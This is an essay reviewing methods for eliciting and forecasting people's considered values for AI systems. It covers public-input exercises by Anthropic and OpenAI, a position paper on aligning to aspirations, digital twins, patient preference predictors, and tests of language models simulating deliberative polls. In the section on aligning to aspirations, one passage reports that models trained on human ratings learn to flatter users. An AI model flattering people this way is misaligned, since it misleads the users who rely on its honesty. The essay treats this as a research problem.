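Anthropic's 2023 collective constitution was an early attempt to measure values through public input. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 people to help draft principles for an AI system. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to submit statements and vote on each other's. The organizers looked for statements with broad support among people who otherwise voted differently.

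Voting on statements rewards agreement among people's current views, and vague statements are the easiest to agree on. Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a rival method, cite statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for that statement and still disagree about whether the right thing is to encourage a lonely user to see friends or to leave him alone.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, while most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of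 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This comes close to testing the forecasts implicit in a specification, because it compares the specification's text with what other people want. But it tests people's present views about particular replies, and the result depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the text. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so they might have matched people's rankings even without the Model Spec. The company could check by having the same model rank the replies without the text and measuring how far agreement fell.

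OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes. In one method, a language model suggested new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a language model then checked against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method is harder to use with large numbers of people.

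The public's input changed the text only where OpenAI's internal reviewers agreed. They adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially its own platform-level rules. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized their own views.

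OpenAI had some good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal. Someone ranking replies to one political question has no need to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same assistant for targeted persuasion. Organizers of a deliberative poll could include that concern in the briefing and check whether participants changed their minds. Without such a step, reviewers who override the public on these grounds are themselves forecasting what people would think if they considered the wider effects. OpenAI accepts that future work needs to give people more context and time to deliberate.

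OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public input as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The October 2026 revision says that models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. The person using the model therefore has considerable influence over its replies.

### Aligning AI to aspirations

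All these methods start from what people say, even if they then give people time to reconsider. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, argues that developers should not use aggregated preferences as the main target. It proposes that AI systems pursue competence, meaning that they solve people's actual problems, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers could adapt a system to local opinion only where it would still meet this minimum standard.

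Their first argument is that what people reward differs from what they want on reflection. People say they want honest and accurate AI, but they tend to rate replies higher when the replies agree with them, so a system trained on those ratings learns to flatter. Another of their points is that many people hold values that AI companies publicly reject. About 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. An assistant that copied local opinion would endorse physical punishment in those countries.

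Kazeev and Phan describe their standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. This is a forecast of considered values, and some evidence supports it. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with one. The people who ranked replies for OpenAI largely agreed with the Model Spec on honesty, which suggests that raters don't always reward flattery. However, they were judging replies to prompts that OpenAI had selected, and people value honesty more easily when the unwelcome truth is about someone else.

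The standard doesn't depend entirely on this forecast. Kazeev and Phan also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. This is a good reason to include them in a value target, though Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that it doesn't settle what goals people should pursue.

Critics might object that a minimum standard chosen by experts lacks democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have supported discrimination. They worry that a negotiation among people with harmful values could endorse those values. America in One Room is somewhat reassuring because several positions that began with majority support lost it over the weekend, but the procedure does not guarantee that opinions will improve.

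Supporters of public input and supporters of a minimum standard could still agree about much of the chat-assistant rule. No outside test can establish how much company a person should want, so Kazeev and Phan would let AI systems adapt to different people's values on this kind of tradeoff. A deliberative poll could help the designer decide how strongly the assistant should encourage users to see friends. But the minimum standard would not allow the assistant to exaggerate the dangers of loneliness to persuade a user to go out, even if the designer correctly predicted that the user would later be glad he went.

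## Language models as forecasters of considered values

A designer who can't run a deliberative poll on every question might instead ask a language model what users would conclude after reflection. The alignment researcher Jan Leike suggested something similar in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), which discusses using language models to build toward Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A model's training text comes from far more people than a designer could meet, and the model can produce forecasts about thousands of rules in an afternoon.

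Researchers set up such a forecast in two main ways. In the first, they give the model an interview with one person, or that person's past answers, and have it predict their answers to new questions. Some call the result a digital twin. In the second, they give the model only a list of traits, such as age, sex, region and party, and have it answer as someone with those traits would. Repeating this with many profiles produces a simulated public.

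Most tests of both designs concern people's present answers. Only a few compare models with people before and after deliberation.

### Predicting one person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) is the most detailed test of the first design. The researchers used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys. A model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, and asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later.

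| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic traits | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained further on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

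Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, but on this measure, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% without using any information about individuals. A model given the interview and survey answers together scores 72.8/79.5, or 92%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the simple rule's accuracy (59.3%) and people's own consistency (79.5%) a model closes. The model closed (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, of this gap with the interview and survey answers, but only 5% with demographic traits.

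People's consistency in answering the same question is a useful benchmark for forecasters, but a forecaster can exceed it. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time. Two of their answers will match 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time, while a forecaster who always predicts the usual answer will be right 89% of the time.

More information about a person did not help the model predict choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic traits alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. An interview may show what people say they value but not how they weigh it against money.

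Digital twins did much worse on unfamiliar topics. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions in the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), then ran 19 new studies with the same people on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic traits and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answer was about as far from the human average as the average from a survey of ten people would typically be.

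These results differ partly because Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the survey. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A rule about AI companionship is probably more like Peng and colleagues' new topics, unless the company first interviews users about loneliness and technology. A model can also look better than it is if its training data included the test questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that this may be the case for classic psychological tasks.

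### Predicting patients' wishes

Doctors could use a similar method when a patient can no longer decide about treatment. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. It would use many people's survey answers about imagined medical situations to predict what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons.

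Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed predicting a patient's preferences with a language model trained further on text by or about that patient (*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, 2024). In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

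The closest test used other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models based on data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. One used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and the third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether participants would want resuscitation better than participants' partners did. Their highest accuracy was 70.6%, only slightly above the 68% that the 2006 review found for human surrogates. As with the surrogates' accuracy, this figure should also be compared with the accuracy of making the same prediction for everyone.

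*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalized predictors are unnecessary if the patient left clear evidence of their wishes, and unhelpful if they didn't, because the model must then rely on what similar people want. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a predictor can be useful between these extremes, since their model often inferred answers that people had never stated. But no prediction from past data can anticipate every change of mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably.

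Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion to have the model draft a patient's instructions while the patient can still correct them. A company could similarly show users its forecast of what they would endorse. Users' corrections would reveal mistakes about their present views, but not about views they have yet to form.

### Simulating a public

Simulated publics can differ greatly from real ones even before they deliberate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 640 fictional Koreans, varied by sex, age, education and region, with national survey results on eight policy questions. The simulated percentages differed from the survey percentages by an average of 31 points when each citizen had a full personal profile, 30 points with only those four traits, and 41 points with no personal information. On one housing question,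 98% of the simulated citizens chose an option that 53% of real respondents favored.

The simulated citizens were also too alike. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. The simulation was no better than chance at predicting which of two groups would be more supportive. It was right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties.

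Adding more simulated citizens can't fix this, because they all come from one model and share its systematic error.

Other researchers have found related errors:

- *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models overestimate how common the main opinion is within a group and often leave out minority views.
- *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes older models that exaggerated differences between groups. When told to answer as men or women, they gave significantly different responses even to a set of obvious claims such as "A circle is round".
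- *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers over-represent some populations, and that adding personal profiles reduces the problem without removing it.
- *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that models' bias on a worldwide survey of values changes from topic to topic, so a company can't correct every forecast by the same amount.

Detailed information about individuals can reduce several of these errors. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions from demographic traits varied 70% as much as people's real answers, and the figure rose to 87% with interviews and surveys. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. *Probable but Not Valid* cites studies in which further training on survey data brought models' answers closer to those of real groups.

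### Advice on questions that divide people

A designer might skip the simulation and treat a model's own advice as a sign of what people would endorse. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared such advice with people's preferences. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and had ten people choose the better action in each. They then instructed 25 models to recommend a single action and collected 20 replies per dilemma from each model.

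When people split about evenly, a model's 20 replies still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Replies from models built by ten companies and research groups agreed at least 83% of the time, so a designer who consults a second model won't necessarily get an independent answer.

When at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the most advanced models recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of cases. In one case, a user had five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. The small sample may explain some of the disagreements. If the wider population were evenly divided on a question, at least eight of ten people would still agree about 11% of the time.

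The models were giving advice, not forecasting opinion. If the reasons for calling a friend are slightly stronger than the reasons against, a model might recommend it every time without implying that everyone would agree. So the results mainly show that the designer shouldn't read 20 identical replies as a forecast of 100% support. She could instead ask the model for a percentage, or calculate one from the probability it assigns to each answer. *Speak vs. Know* shows that these two methods can disagree even about which answer is the most common.

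### Predicting change after deliberation

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether models can predict how reflection changes opinions, using data from America in One Room. Wali and Tayyab gave models the participants' demographic traits and had the models answer the questionnaire with and without balanced briefing materials.

The table shows results for five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they "don't know enough". Answers were on a scale from 0 to 10, and a positive change means more hostility. The last column is the distance between each change and the participants' own change.

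| Source of the prediction | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual participants | −0.21 | |
| Assume no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

None of the models did better than assuming no change. Three got the direction right but exaggerated the change by a factor of five to seven. GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong, but its error was smaller than theirs. It did better on policy questions, moving in the opposite direction to the participants on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the other party.

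Much of the simulated change may have been unrelated to the arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, simulated hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among real people after a weekend of discussion.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the participants talked to each other and questioned experts, while the models received only the briefing. DeepSeek's result might be about right for people who only read the briefing, since briefing alone changed few opinions in some earlier polls. All five models are older than the best models now available.

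Jang and colleagues tested newer models and included simulated discussion. In 2017, a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Jang's team gave six models the traits of 498 real respondents, had them read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and ran three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

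Initial support in the simulations ranged from 29% to 89%. After discussion it ranged from 31% to 49%, so all six models produced a majority for stopping construction. The closest result was 10 points too low, whereas someone who saw the first survey and assumed no change would have been 2 points off.

The discussions looked realistic, but what the simulated participants said to each other had little effect on the outcome. When Jang and colleagues hid the other participants' contributions, final support changed by at most 9 points. In another test, they presented an argument against a simulated participant's position as something that participant had said earlier, and 81% to 93% switched sides. Real people discussing a reactor would surely notice that they had never made the argument.

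Simulated groups can also agree too much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares simulated groups with human groups on a problem that has a correct answer. When the problem was rewritten so that models couldn't rely on a memorized solution, the simulated groups agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers.

These failures don't rule out using models as forecasters. Both teams had models play participants instead of asking them directly what percentage would support each proposal after deliberation. *Probable but Not Valid* cites earlier research in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Predicting a deliberative poll may be harder, but a model could predict the percentage accurately without simulating a realistic conversation.

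### Scoring a forecast of deliberation

A fair test would give a model the first questionnaire's results, the briefing materials and a description of the event, then ask for the final percentages. The organizers could score the answers against a forecast of no change. If *B* is support before deliberation, *A* is support afterwards and *F* is the forecast, the score across all proposals is:

1 − Σ(*F* − *A*)² / Σ(*B* − *A*)²

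A perfect forecast scores 1, assuming no change scores 0, and any forecast less accurate than assuming no change scores below 0. In America in One Room, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34% among Republicans. Among Democrats, support for the $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, and support for the Paris agreement rose from 89% to 91%. A model that forecast 50%, 75% and 90% for these three results would have total squared error of 256 + 256 + 1 = 513, compared with 961 + 529 + 4 = 1,494 for assuming no change, so it would score 0.66. A model that forecast 5%, 40% and 93% would get every direction right but score only 0.19.

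Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small deliberative poll first to find out how much a model exaggerates, then scaling down its later predictions. This could work if the exaggeration is similar across questions. They advise against using a model that gets the direction wrong on questions about people's identities.

The test should use a poll whose results were not available when the model was trained. All six of Jang and colleagues' models could state the outcome of the Korean poll when asked directly, so a direct forecast of that poll would have tested memory. Human forecasters should receive the same materials, because the designer needs to know whether the model forecasts better than she does.

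### When a model repeats its designers' views

If a company trains a model on its designers' judgments about good values and then uses it to forecast what users would value, the forecast can become circular. *Constitutional AI Alignment* explains that Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution at various stages of training. If the designers' judgments are wrong about what people would endorse, the model's forecast may repeat the mistake.

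Suppose the designer expects 75% of users to support the chat-assistant rule after a day of discussion, but the true figure is 55%. Without training on her judgments, the model would have forecast 60%. If training moves its forecast four-fifths of the way toward hers, it will say 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 75 = 72%. She will see two forecasts within 3 points of each other and may become more confident, although the second is mostly her own view returned to her. (The numbers are invented.)

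A company could measure this influence by training two copies of a model, one to favor nudging and the other to oppose it, then asking both how many users would support the rule. If the first estimated 75% and the second 50%, the values they had been trained on would explain the 25-point gap. The experiment would also directly test language models for something like the false consensus effect, which researchers don't seem to have done. Dawes's defense of projection would not apply, because the copies' opinions were chosen by the company and carry no information about users.

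Even if both copies gave the same forecast, they could share an error from their original training text. A commenter on *Alignment: "Do What I Would Have Wanted You to Do"*, a LessWrong post, points out that the internet already contains made-up examples of what a well-aligned AI would say, so a model trained to predict text may imitate them. Similarly, much of what people have written about what others would want "on reflection" is guesswork, which naive realism and projection may have biased.

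Training a model on the answers people gave before and after deliberation would make it rely less on guesswork. The further training in Park and colleagues' study improved predictions of people's present answers, but a company would need results from many deliberative polls to improve predictions of their considered answers. If the same organizers wrote the briefings for all of those polls, the model could still learn to predict the effects of their framing.
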